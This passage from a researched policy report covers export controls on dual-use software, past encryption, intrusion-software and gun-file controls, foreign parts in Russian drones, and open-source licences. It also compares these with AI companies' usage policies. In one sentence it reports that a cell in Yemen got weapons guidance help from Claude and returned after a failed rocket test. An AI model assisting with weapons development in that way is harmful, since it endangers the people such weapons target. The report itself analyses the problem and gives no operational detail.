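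The entry belonged to a temporary series, in which each control lasts one year unless the bureau extends it. The bureau may extend a control twice if the US government has proposed it to international partners. The government proposed this one to the Wassenaar Arrangement in the first year, but the pandemic prevented a formal meeting in 2020 and left too little time for the subject in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the control a second time, to 6 January 2023. A longer extension would have required the under secretary to find, in a published notice, that it served national security or foreign policy.

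CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulations from June 2026, shows no such extension. It still gives the 2023 date and lists no later amendment. The software has apparently become "EAR99", the label for items that the EAR cover but the Commerce list does not specify. The table still includes the entry, but this does not mean that the control is in force, because the table also includes an epoxy material whose date passed in 2016.

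### The 2018 consultation on computer vision

The geospatial entry came after a much wider consultation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*, the act neither defines these terms nor explains how to tell them apart.

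In November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, giving the public one month to suggest which technologies it should consider controlling. The review listed 14 broad categories, which included computer vision (such as object recognition), navigation, micro-drones and swarming, along with machine translation and game playing. The bureau noted that existing rules restricted these categories only for certain destinations, end uses and end users. It wanted to find specific technologies within them that it could control without harming American leadership.

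The act requires officials to consider whether other countries are developing a technology, how controls would affect American developers, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. All three factors would probably weigh against controlling general object recognition, because researchers in many countries work on it, American companies sell it in ordinary products, and anyone can download capable versions.

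*Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a June 2021 analysis for a commission that advises Congress on China, criticised a "significant delay" in producing the list and a lack of clarity about the method. The law firm Torres Trade Law reported that the bureau later stopped distinguishing emerging from foundational technologies and called both "Section 1758 technologies", after the relevant part of the act. By 2025 the bureau had published further consultations and sent Congress ten reports on the subject, according to *Export Controls* (GAO, 2025), a review by the congressional audit office.

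None of this seems to have produced a general control on object recognition or swarming robots. The geospatial entry may be the closest result for computer vision, but its connection to section 1758 is loose. The bureau did not mention that section when it created the entry in 2020, though in 2022 it described the control as consistent with it. The lack of a broader rule may reflect caution as much as delay, since a control on object recognition would have affected car makers and camera companies long before it hindered a foreign army.

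### Rules about the buyer and the end use

An ordinary tracking library is probably EAR99, but its seller still has to consider the buyer. According to GAO, EAR99 items generally need no licence unless they are going to a prohibited end use or end user, or to an embargoed or sanctioned destination. Part 744 of the EAR contains most of the end-use and end-user rules, including the Entity List, which names organisations the government believes may act against American security or foreign policy.

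The military end-use rule in part 744 depends on what the exporter knows. It defines a military end use as incorporating an item into military equipment, or using it to support the operation, maintenance, development or production of such equipment. Because the definition includes development and production, using a program to help engineers test a missile can count as a military end use even if no part of the program ends up in the missile.

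In mid-2024, the rule applied to every item subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but only to a list of items for China and a handful of other countries. EAR99 software was not on that list, so an American company could have sent its tracker to an arms manufacturer in China without breaking this rule, even if it knew about the weapon.

Another rule in part 744 might have stopped the sale. It covers any item that the exporter knows is for a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres in certain countries, including China. A short-range attack drone would usually fall outside it, and the outcome would then depend on whether the buyer was on the Entity List. In July 2024 the bureau proposed extending the military rule to all items subject to the EAR and to more countries. It also proposed restricting Americans' support for foreign military, intelligence and security services,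 even when they export nothing. In June 2025 GAO still described these restrictions as a proposal.

End-use controls can treat identical code differently depending on the buyer, so they can allow a sale to a farm and block one to a missile factory. The code doesn't show who will use it or for what, so the exporter has to ask the customer and watch for warning signs, such as a bakery ordering a flight controller. The government can also check buyers before it grants a licence and visit them after delivery. These visits are less effective for software than for equipment such as machine tools, because copies of a program are much harder to trace.

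Officials can also disagree about the same application. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review licence applications alongside Commerce, and they have a formal process for resolving disputes. GAO found that Commerce did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information. Reviewers may therefore be judging from different facts, even when a written application names the buyer and the product. Officials from the other departments also complained that Commerce had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. Commerce replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

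### Published software

Published software is generally not subject to the EAR, so these controls don't apply to it. Publishing software means making it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a website that anyone can visit is enough. Exceptions include certain encryption software and files that a machine can use to make a gun.

If the camera company posts its tracking library for anyone to download, the end-use rules no longer apply to the library, because they cover only items subject to the EAR. A missile maker can then download it without the company needing a licence, though the company may need one to email the same library privately to the missile maker. A licence requirement could do little to keep a missile maker from code that is already public, and it would burden every university and hobbyist that shares software. Still, exempting published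 code seems backwards if the aim is to keep it from weapons makers.

The exclusion covers only what someone has published. If the company privately adapts the library for the missile, the exclusion does not cover the new version merely because most of its code is public. Research that scientists intend to publish has its own exclusion, and the bureau promised in its 2018 consultation not to extend its authority to such "fundamental research".

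The ITAR are stricter. They exclude information in the public domain, but the State Department has taken the position that people need permission before they put controlled technical data there. Developers of an orchard-surveying drone swarm could not safely assume that posting their flight control software online would remove it from the munitions list.

### How the EU compares

The European Union's main dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, uses the same three methods. Its list combines the Wassenaar and Missile Technology Control Regime lists with those of other international groups. Member states control military goods under their own laws. Like the American rules, the regulation generally leaves out software in the public domain.

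Many entries in the European regulation use the term "specially designed", but the regulation doesn't define it. It has no counterpart to the American sequence of catches and releases, and it doesn't require developers to produce documents from the time of development. A European camera company with no records might therefore do better than an American one, because it could use other evidence of its purpose, but it would have a harder time predicting the result.

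The EU's military end-use control is narrower than the American one in that it applies only if the destination or the purchasing country is under an arms embargo, but wider in that it can then cover any unlisted dual-use item. Military end use includes incorporating the item into military goods, or using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain them. A tracker for a missile would count, but it is less clear whether a program that helps engineers design the missile would count as "equipment".

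An exporter needs authorisation if the national authority has told it that an item may be for such a use. An exporter that already knows this must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation. Member states may also control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. National authorities make these decisions, so companies in Germany and Spain could get different answers about the same tracking library.

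## Why did earlier software controls fail or misfire?

The tracking library is invented, but governments have tried to control three real kinds of software that many people had good reasons to use or share: encryption programs, hacking tools and files for printing guns. The controls on encryption and hacking tools covered a lot of legitimate work. The control on gun files covered much less, but the files spread anyway. The foreign electronics in Russian and Iranian drones are a useful comparison because chips, unlike software, can't be copied for free.

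### Encryption as a munition

For most of the twentieth century, the main users of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, were armies, diplomats and spies. The US Munitions List covered it alongside missiles and tanks. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court quotes a State Department official's explanation that the spread of encryption products could make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the US government.

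The list defined encryption software by its function, and by the 1990s banks, online shops and ordinary computer users needed the same function. Officials used key length to separate weak encryption, which companies could export fairly easily, from strong encryption. Netscape therefore made a 40-bit version of its web browser for foreigners and a 128-bit version for Americans. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 128-bit key about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In 1995 a French researcher decrypted a message from the 40-bit version in about eight days, using computers that were otherwise idle.

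Exporters and officials would always agree on whether an encryption key had 40 bits. But the 40-bit limit applied regardless of what the encryption was for, so a shopper in Lyon got the same weak protection as a foreign army.

The army could also get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether he had broken export law, then dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world were using PGP, and convicting him would not have taken their copies away.

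Officials also had to decide what counted as software. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The department ruled that he could export the book freely but that the disk was a munition. Karn sued, and a federal court in Washington ruled against him in 1996. Later regulations kept the distinction between paper and disks, though the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. PGP's supporters took advantage of the distinction by printing its source code in books, exporting the books legally and scanning them in Europe.

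### Was source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in two short programs and in English instructions that repeated the programs almost word for word. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. In June 1995, after he sued, it said that the paper did not need a licence but the programs and instructions did.

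Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest the munitions rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn data into a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back. He wanted to show that anyone could build an encryption system from a public hash function. His programs left out the hash function, so they could not encrypt anything until someone added one, but the State Department still classified them as munitions because it treated them as encryption software. A list of forbidden functions has this weakness whenever people can build a forbidden function from permitted ones, as they can with a weapon's guidance software.

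Two of the three appeal judges sided with Bernstein in May 1999. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning official control over speech before publication. They objected mainly to the procedure, because officials had no clear criteria, an application had no deadline once it reached the President, and no court could review the final decision. They did not treat all software as expressive, and said that much of it "surely is not".

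The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought that encryption code was mainly a tool for building a machine, and that most people who download it want to protect their messages and have no interest in discussing the algorithm. He cited a 1998 ruling against Peter Junger, a law professor whose textbook the government had cleared for export while requiring a licence for his programs.

Nelson's description fits most robotics code. A farm that downloads a tracker wants its drone to follow a tractor. But a university group may publish the same tracker to explain a new method, so the majority's view is also right in some cases. How far the law protects the code may depend on what its author is doing with it, which also makes weapons code hard to define.

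The courts never settled the matter. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case before more judges. Another appeals court revived Junger's case in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. By then, the government had given up most of the control. President Clinton moved oversight of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996. In January 2000, a new rule let companies sell mass-market encryption to most countries after a single review and let programmers post source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits contributed to this, but American software companies had also complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

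### Hacking tools and the people who test for flaws

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control spyware. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) describes the targets as internet monitoring centres and the "state trojans" that governments plant on people's devices. The agreed text called such programs "intrusion software".

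The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the American draft rule, reproduces the two-part definition of intrusion software. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or alter data, or change a program's normal course so that it runs instructions from outside. The controls applied to the systems that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software and to the technology for developing it.

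This describes spyware accurately, but it also describes the tools of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and find weak points. A test that the antivirus program catches at once reveals little about what a skilled attacker could do, so testers need to avoid detection too. The bureau knew that the description covered such tools, since the draft stated that the entries included penetration-testing products.

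The draft also counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology, and it required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. An American who found a flaw in a German company's program might have needed a licence to send that company an unpublished account of how to exploit it. Sharing the account with a foreign colleague in the same American office could also count as an export. Officials would have refused licences by default for products that supported "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

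The digital-rights group EFF (2015) objected that the draft US rules could cover vulnerability reporting, jailbreaking (removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device) and fuzzing (feeding a program faulty input to see whether it breaks). It noted that the British rules, based on the same agreement, affected none of these. Export Law Blog (2015) considered the definition too broad and reported that the EU had adopted the international text in October 2014. Testers in London and Boston could therefore have faced different rules for the same program, even though their governments had agreed on one text.

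The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments and decided that redrafting the American rule would not be enough, so the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to change the Wassenaar text itself. According to the bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the new wording referred to "command and control" to fit malicious tools more closely. It excluded products limited to basic software updates, as well as technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.

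The American rule took effect in January 2022, eight years after the original agreement. Its licence exception allows exports to most countries, with limits for certain governments and for private buyers in certain places. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on an information system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. In *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), the law firm DLA Piper called the exception "highly fact-specific" and thought it would help with only a narrow set of exports. The bureau expected minimal impact. It counted 980 shipments in 2020 in the older categories that the rule amended, of which 120 would now need a licence.

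By then the rule had a safe harbour for researchers, limits on buyers and a permission test. None of these depends on what the code does. The hacking section of Anthropic's usage policy combines similar elements. A weapons policy could not use the permission test, but it could copy the safe harbours for named activities.

### Did spyware companies sell less?

There is little evidence that earlier software controls failed or misfired, and most of it concerns individual companies. Leaked emails in 2015 exposed the customers of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware firm that had been selling abroad with a general licence from its own government. Italy withdrew that permission in 2016 for sales outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which had already gone into insolvency, with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence.

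These cases suggest that a licensing rule can give officials a reason to investigate and can make managers personally liable. Its main limit is that a licence restrains sales only if the issuing government wants to restrain them. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware with approval from Israel's defence ministry. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List. The listing was based on the company's conduct, so no one had to define intrusion software.

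The control did not apply to published software. Metasploit, a popular set of tools for breaking into computers, has a free version that anyone can download. A criminal could use it without asking anyone, while a firm with a private product for the same work had to study the rules of several countries.

### Files that print a gun

Gun files are much easier to define than encryption or hacking tools. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by Cody Wilson, posted the design of a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down because they might be technical data under the munitions rules. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

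Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015 and lost an early appeal. In a settlement made public in July 2018, the government agreed to let it publish the files and to pay some of its legal costs. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement on 31 July, but the organisation had put the files back online several days earlier.

The government's next rule, published in January 2020, was more precise. It moved most non-military guns to the Commerce Department's regulations, which usually don't apply to published software. Under the rule, they do apply to a file on the internet, but only if it is ready for a machine to use in making a firearm, or the frame or receiver that forms its core. The rule took effect in full in 2021, after more litigation by the states.

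This definition covers little that is unrelated to guns. A file that is ready to print a pistol frame has no use in a warehouse robot, and the rule doesn't cover a history of pistols or a drawing in a magazine. It does restrict collectors and hobbyists who want to share designs for guns they may lawfully make at home. A file that still needs conversion before a machine can use it may escape the rule, although the conversion can be simple.

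Even so, the rule could not retrieve the earlier copies, and anonymous users kept posting new designs. As an export rule, it also did not forbid Americans from sharing the files with each other, provided foreigners could not access them.

Some states have tried to fill that gap. New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018 (Courthouse News Service, *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code*, 2026). The state then made it illegal to give such files to anyone except licensed gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, but on 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of its complaint. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the judges rejected the argument that all code is speech and set out a five-factor test for deciding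 when it is.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lacked facts that a plaintiff must now give. According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, those facts must show that the regulated use of the code communicates ideas instead of working purely as a tool. The Third Circuit did not decide that gun files can never meet this test. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling even improves technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. Knapp's *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026) reports that the court refused to reconsider in April. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

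New Jersey can enforce its law much more easily against an organisation with a name, an address and a director than against an anonymous user who reposts the same file from abroad.

### A sensor's journey into a drone

Investigators can seldom trace a copied program, but they can read the batch number on a chip. Ukraine's military intelligence service takes apart captured and crashed weapons and publishes what it finds in a database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*. The database listed nearly 5,200 components in 179 weapons in October 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals foreign components in Russian weapons* (2025), and 5,816 in 202 in August 2026, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026). On 13 November 2026, it listed 6,377 components in 214 weapons.

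The database probably grew because investigators examined more kinds of weapon, since it held 29 or 30 components per weapon on all three dates. The rising total therefore does not establish that more parts are getting through. A part's listing also does not prove that anyone broke the law, because many manufacturers are Chinese and some parts are very ordinary.

The samples that intelligence officers showed diplomats in August included an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which they said came from a Russian cruise missile. Nvidia sells this small computer for running AI models on robots and cameras. The overlap between civilian robots and weapons thus extends to the hardware that runs their perception software.

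Iran's weapons also contain foreign parts. UNN's *The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine expanded its database of foreign components* describes entries for the Iranian Shahed-107 drone. Daly (2026), in *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones*, calls it an open question whether the supply chains that serve Russia now also reach Iran.

The Geran-2 drone, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, is the best-documented case. In 2025 one came down without exploding, and investigators found a small Austrian sensor in it. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond* traces the sensor's route. Its manufacturer, ams-OSRAM, delivered it to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024. It then went to a company in China that ams-OSRAM regarded as the end user, under contract terms that prohibited military use.

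The sensor probably reached Russia inside a Chinese servo drive, a motor unit that moves a drone's control surfaces. If so, ams-OSRAM may have identified its own customer correctly without knowing anything about that customer's buyers. A Bosch spark plug entered the same drone as part of a Chinese engine. The German chipmaker Infineon puts a "No Russia" clause in its distribution agreements and prints the prohibition on every delivery note, but more than 20 Russian trading companies imported its products in 2024 without its consent. The shippers were wholesalers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey, which have not joined the sanctions and whose traders are not bound by any contract with Infineon.

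American parts can end up in attack drones within months. A Ukrainian official told RBC-Ukraine (2026) that Shahed drones used in late March 2026 contained American parts from late 2025.

### What the controls did achieve

A database of parts that got through doesn't show how many the controls kept out. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study for the institute of the Kyiv School of Economics, estimates this from trade records for 50 types of goods that Western governments consider critical to Russian weapons, including chips, navigation equipment and machine tools. Russia's imports of these goods have fallen by more than half in value, although its arms factories need more of them than before the war. Direct exports from the countries that impose the controls have almost disappeared.

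Russia now buys about three quarters of these goods from China. In 2025 Chinese sellers charged Russian buyers a premium of about 300 percent, or four times what other customers paid. Across all suppliers, however, Russia's average premium over world prices was below 50 percent for most of the war. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, and Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes. They also warn that the results depend heavily on how one handles odd prices and mixed units.

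Other research supports the finding that controls raise costs. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that export-controlled Chinese goods became 87 percent more expensive for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods going elsewhere (The Moscow Times, 2025). Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports from the same research that China's exports of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76 percent in value but fell by 13 percent in volume. The Latvian security agency SAB (2026) cites Russian estimates that sanctioned Western goods cost Russia an extra $130 billion from 2022 to 2025.

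Some of the evidence is weaker than its supporters suggest. Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian official said newer drones contain virtually no Dutch parts and called this "direct proof" of success. This suggests that one route has closed, but the factory may have switched to Chinese parts. Euronews' *German-made components found in Russian drones despite EU sanctions* (2026) gives figures showing that Russia launched a record 6,462 Shahed-type drones in March 2026.

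Without the controls, Russian drones would probably be cheaper and more numerous. The controls also work well on companies that have something to lose. Infineon closed its Russian subsidiaries, and Bosch told its staff worldwide to do no business with Russia or Belarus. Law enforcement can pursue the middlemen, and Ukraine's sanctions envoy credits the FBI with shutting down quite a few supply routes.

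### Five causes, and what changes for an AI service

The controls had different weaknesses, which the table separates.

| Cause of failure | Encryption | Hacking tools | Gun files | Drone parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition also covers legitimate work | Yes | Yes | Only a little | Yes, for common parts |
| Copies cost nothing | Yes | Yes, once published | Yes | No |
| The seller cannot verify the end use | Yes | Often | Hardly matters | Yes |
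| Other countries have different rules | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Free-speech law limits the control | Yes | Partly, through the exemption for published software | Possibly; still in court | No |

The gun files show that even a well-defined control can fail when people can copy the software. Controls on drone parts, which are expensive to copy, can also fail if sellers lose track of their goods and some countries don't cooperate.

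Unlike a government at the border, an AI company that hosts its own model sees the requests and can close an account. This helps with some of the five causes much more than with others.

If a usage policy bans "weapons development" without saying how that applies to a tracker, the company's staff and classifiers have the same difficulty as the officials who read Bernstein's programs. But the company can rewrite its policy in a few weeks. Governments took four years to revise the controls on intrusion software, and every Wassenaar member had to agree to the changes.

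Copying remains a problem for the code a model writes, but not for the model itself. Everyone who downloaded PGP had the complete program for good. Someone who gets a guidance routine from Claude also keeps it, but loses Claude's help with it if Anthropic closes the account. Weapons software rarely works the first time, so losing that help matters. The cell in Yemen came back to Claude within hours of its failed rocket test. If Anthropic had closed its account, the cell would have had to find the fault some other way.

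An AI company also knows more about end use than the sensor maker ams-OSRAM, which had an order, an address in Hong Kong and a promise. The AI company may have months of conversation, including test results and names of targets. This advantage is greatest for large projects that customers return to often and smallest for a single request for a tracker, which reveals about as much as an order for one sensor. The company loses this advantage when a customer passes finished code to somebody else, or when it agrees not to see the prompts, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

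Differences between countries matter less, since one company can apply one policy to its users everywhere, but policies differ between companies. A person whom Anthropic refuses can try Grok, whose rules name only weapons of mass destruction, or an open-weight model that nobody supervises. Russia paid China high prices when it made a similar switch. A programmer who changes models may pay nothing extra, so the deterrent has to be worse results. In Anthropic's drone tests, the open-weight model hit the vehicle far less often than the best Claude model. That deterrent will weaken if open-weight models catch up.

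Usage policies also deter people less than export laws do, because breaking an export law can lead to prison, while breaking a usage policy usually leads to a closed account. A robotics company with hundreds of engineers on one contract will take the risk of losing its account seriously and ask its lawyers before it accepts a military order. A small group has little reason to do so if it can open another account.

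Free-speech law mostly doesn't apply when a private company refuses to write code, because the First Amendment restricts governments and a company may refuse for any lawful reason. If a government ordered the refusal, First Amendment questions could arise again. Customers therefore lose some protection. The judges in Bernstein's case objected to officials who had no clear criteria, no firm deadline and no outside review, but a company that blocks an engineer's request for a tracker doesn't have to offer any of these safeguards.

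## Can the authors of open code and open models forbid weapons use?

If an AI company blocks an engineer's request, the engineer may not need a model at all, because detectors, trackers and autopilots have been free to download for years, with source code that anyone can read and change. Most of their developers wrote them for hobbyists, students or other researchers. Some have since learned that armies use their work, and they can do much less about it than an AI company, which can close a user's account.

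### A hobby autopilot and a Russian drone

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with small drones. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the operation used 117 drones with one operator each and destroyed 34 percent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers, according to Scroll.media's *Spider’s Web*. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones flew with ArduPilot, a nearly 20-year-old open-source autopilot for hobby aircraft. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says that ArduPilot let the drones continue along their paths autonomously, but that the full details were not yet known.

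Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's three founders, commented under footage of the attack that he had launched the software from his basement 18 years earlier, and added "Crazy." TelecomLive's *Ukraine’s drone attack on Russia used open-source software* reports that another developer was upset, having only wanted to make flying robots. The evidence for ArduPilot's role consists of press reports and Anderson's comment on the video. ArduPilot's role is plausible because so many small drones use the software, but examining a recovered drone would provide stronger evidence.

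Ukrainian specialists have taken apart Russia's V2U attack drones and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the same type of small computer that Ukrainian officers say they recovered from a cruise missile. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes Ukraine's military intelligence service as identifying the Chinese computer built around it as the Leetop A203. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) gives the model as A603, but both report the same Nvidia module. Calibre Defence points out that many companies, including the drone makers Helsing and Skydio, use Jetson computers in their products. Finding one in a wreck shows that the drone could run vision software, but not which software it ran.

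The claim about software is less certain. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says the V2U "reportedly" runs YOLOv5, a free object detector. It also says the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That is an odd description of YOLOv5, which examines one frame at a time and labels each object, for example as a "car". Either the description or the identification of the software may be wrong.

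The drone's autonomy is partly an inference too. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems that let an operator fly them. Those from October and November had no modem or other outside link, so CSIS has good reason to conclude that the later version chooses its own targets. The best-known incident happened earlier, in May, when seven V2Us formed a circle above a village and then attacked near a parcel depot and a market. The Ukrainian expert Serhii Beskrestnov reported that the drones had apparently detected the vehicles and people and decided to attack. But they probably still had modems then, so an operator may have been involved.

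Russia's Lancet drone is a third case, though the evidence is weaker. One operator said in an interview that an AI feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, sells civilian drone software called IRRA that looks for wildfires and faults in energy installations. CSIS takes the similar names as a sign that both use the same software architecture. If so, ZALA didn't need anyone's permission to reuse the code, because it owns it.

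### The researcher who stopped

Joseph Redmon began YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", as a graduate student at the University of Washington. It was fast enough to find objects in live video, which made it popular with roboticists. The 2018 paper on its third version included a bitter joke about the military, which it named as a heavy funder of vision research: "they’ve never done anything horrible like killing lots of people with new technology" (quoted in Import AI, 2018).

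In February 2020, Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped computer vision research because of "military applications and privacy concerns", according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). His statement was part of a discussion about a new rule at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, requiring authors to describe the wider effects of their work. The statement is first-hand evidence of why he stopped, but it doesn't identify any weapon that used YOLO.

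His decision had no visible effect on the spread of YOLO. Redmon had released his code under a joke licence that let people do whatever they wanted with it, so he had no right to withhold it from anyone. A few months after he stopped, the company Ultralytics released YOLOv5, which he didn't write and which the V2U may use as its detector.

*The Real AI Alignment Problem*, a talk Redmon (2026) gave at a workshop on AI for peace, drew on his thinking after he left the field. He has since returned to image analysis for a purpose he chose, working at the research institute Ai2 on models that interpret satellite images for environmental and humanitarian groups. Such software is also useful to armies, which is why the US government briefly restricted exports of one kind in 2020.

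### Vision papers and surveillance patents

More systematic evidence supports Redmon's worry about privacy than his worry about weapons. For a 2025 study in Nature, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and analysed more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers.

The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), a press release on a study of computer vision research. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people. The researchers found that papers often use vague language that can hide what the work could do, such as calling people "objects", so a paper on "multi-object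 tracking" may be about people in a street.

The study contains little about weapons, which it was not designed to measure. Extracting data about people includes detecting a pedestrian so that a car can brake, as well as following a suspect with a camera. A patent that cites a paper doesn't necessarily use the paper's method, and many patents never become products. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and the conference grew enormously over those decades. In a commentary published with the study, Jathan Sadowski wrote of an "intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance by armies, police and companies. His remark is about armies using surveillance and does not show that methods from vision papers are used in guided weapons.

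### Why open-source licences cannot exclude weapons

An author can add a licence term that forbids using a tracker in weapons, but the tracker is then no longer open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition, requires that a licence not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field. The Free Software Foundation's first freedom is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Popular licences such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and the GNU General Public License (GPL) follow this principle.

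Use restrictions in open licences would be hard to follow in practice. A robot's software may combine hundreds of packages by different authors. If one author barred armies, another barred police and a third barred oil companies, the robot's maker would have to check every customer against every list. The authors would also disagree about which uses are wrong. Many programmers who would refuse to help with the V2U would gladly have helped with Ukraine's attack on the bombers. A ban on all military use would apply to both, and the side that takes licences more seriously would lose more.

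ArduPilot is an example of how hard it is to add a ban on weapons use to an existing open project. It uses version 3 of the GPL, which lets anyone who receives the code remove extra restrictions that a contributor has added. A very large number of contributors would have to agree to replace the licence, because each owns the copyright in part of the code. Even then, earlier versions would stay available under the old terms.

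ArduPilot's code of conduct instead asks developers not to knowingly help anyone turn systems that use ArduPilot into weapons. This resembles a usage policy for a hosted model because it restricts help rather than access to the code. A drone maker who asks on the forum why an armed aircraft keeps drifting should get no answer, but can still download the autopilot and read the manual.

YOLOv5's licence has a similar gap. Ultralytics released it under the GPL and later under the closely related AGPL. Both licences require people who distribute a modified version to share their source code with the recipients, but neither forbids using the software in a munition.

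### Licences that forbid harm

Some authors have restricted the use of their software, accepting that it then won't count as open source. In the early 2000s, the programmer Douglas Crockford added a sentence to his licence for the data format JSON: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Crockford says IBM's lawyers asked for an exception because they couldn't be sure what their customers would do, and that he gave IBM and its "minions" permission to use the software for evil. The lawyers had a point, because a company can't check compliance with a word like "evil".

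The Hippocratic License, which the developer Coraline Ada Ehmke started in 2019, is more precise. It relies on human rights standards, and its third version lets an author add optional clauses, including one against military activities. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) adapted the idea for AI models. They grant broad rights to use and change a model but forbid certain uses, and anyone who passes the model on must include the same restrictions. BLOOM, a large language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, made this kind of licence widely known.

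No court appears to have enforced a ban on harmful or military use in any of these licences. But in 2008, in a dispute over model railway software, a US appeals court ruled that an author could sue for copyright infringement when someone ignored the conditions of an open-source licence. A condition against weapons use might be enforceable in the same way, at least for copyrighted source code.

Licence restrictions are harder to enforce for AI models than for code because it is unsettled whether copyright covers a model's trained parameters. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, and someone who gets a copy from a third party may never have agreed to it. The author would also have to discover the breach, which is difficult when the user runs the model in private, and then sue. Few courts could make a foreign army comply. The most likely defendant is a company with lawyers and assets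 at home, but such a company will often obey the clause without a lawsuit, so these licences probably mainly affect people who already intended to follow them.

### Military terms in open-weight licences

Developers of open-weight models have moved away from such clauses. The table lists the terms and release years of some widely used models.

| Model | Licence | Military terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 (Meta, 2023 to 2025) | Meta's own | Bars military and warfare uses; Meta can grant exceptions |
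| Muse Glimmer (Meta, 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| DeepSeek's first models (2023) | DeepSeek's own, on the RAIL pattern | Bars military use "in any way" |
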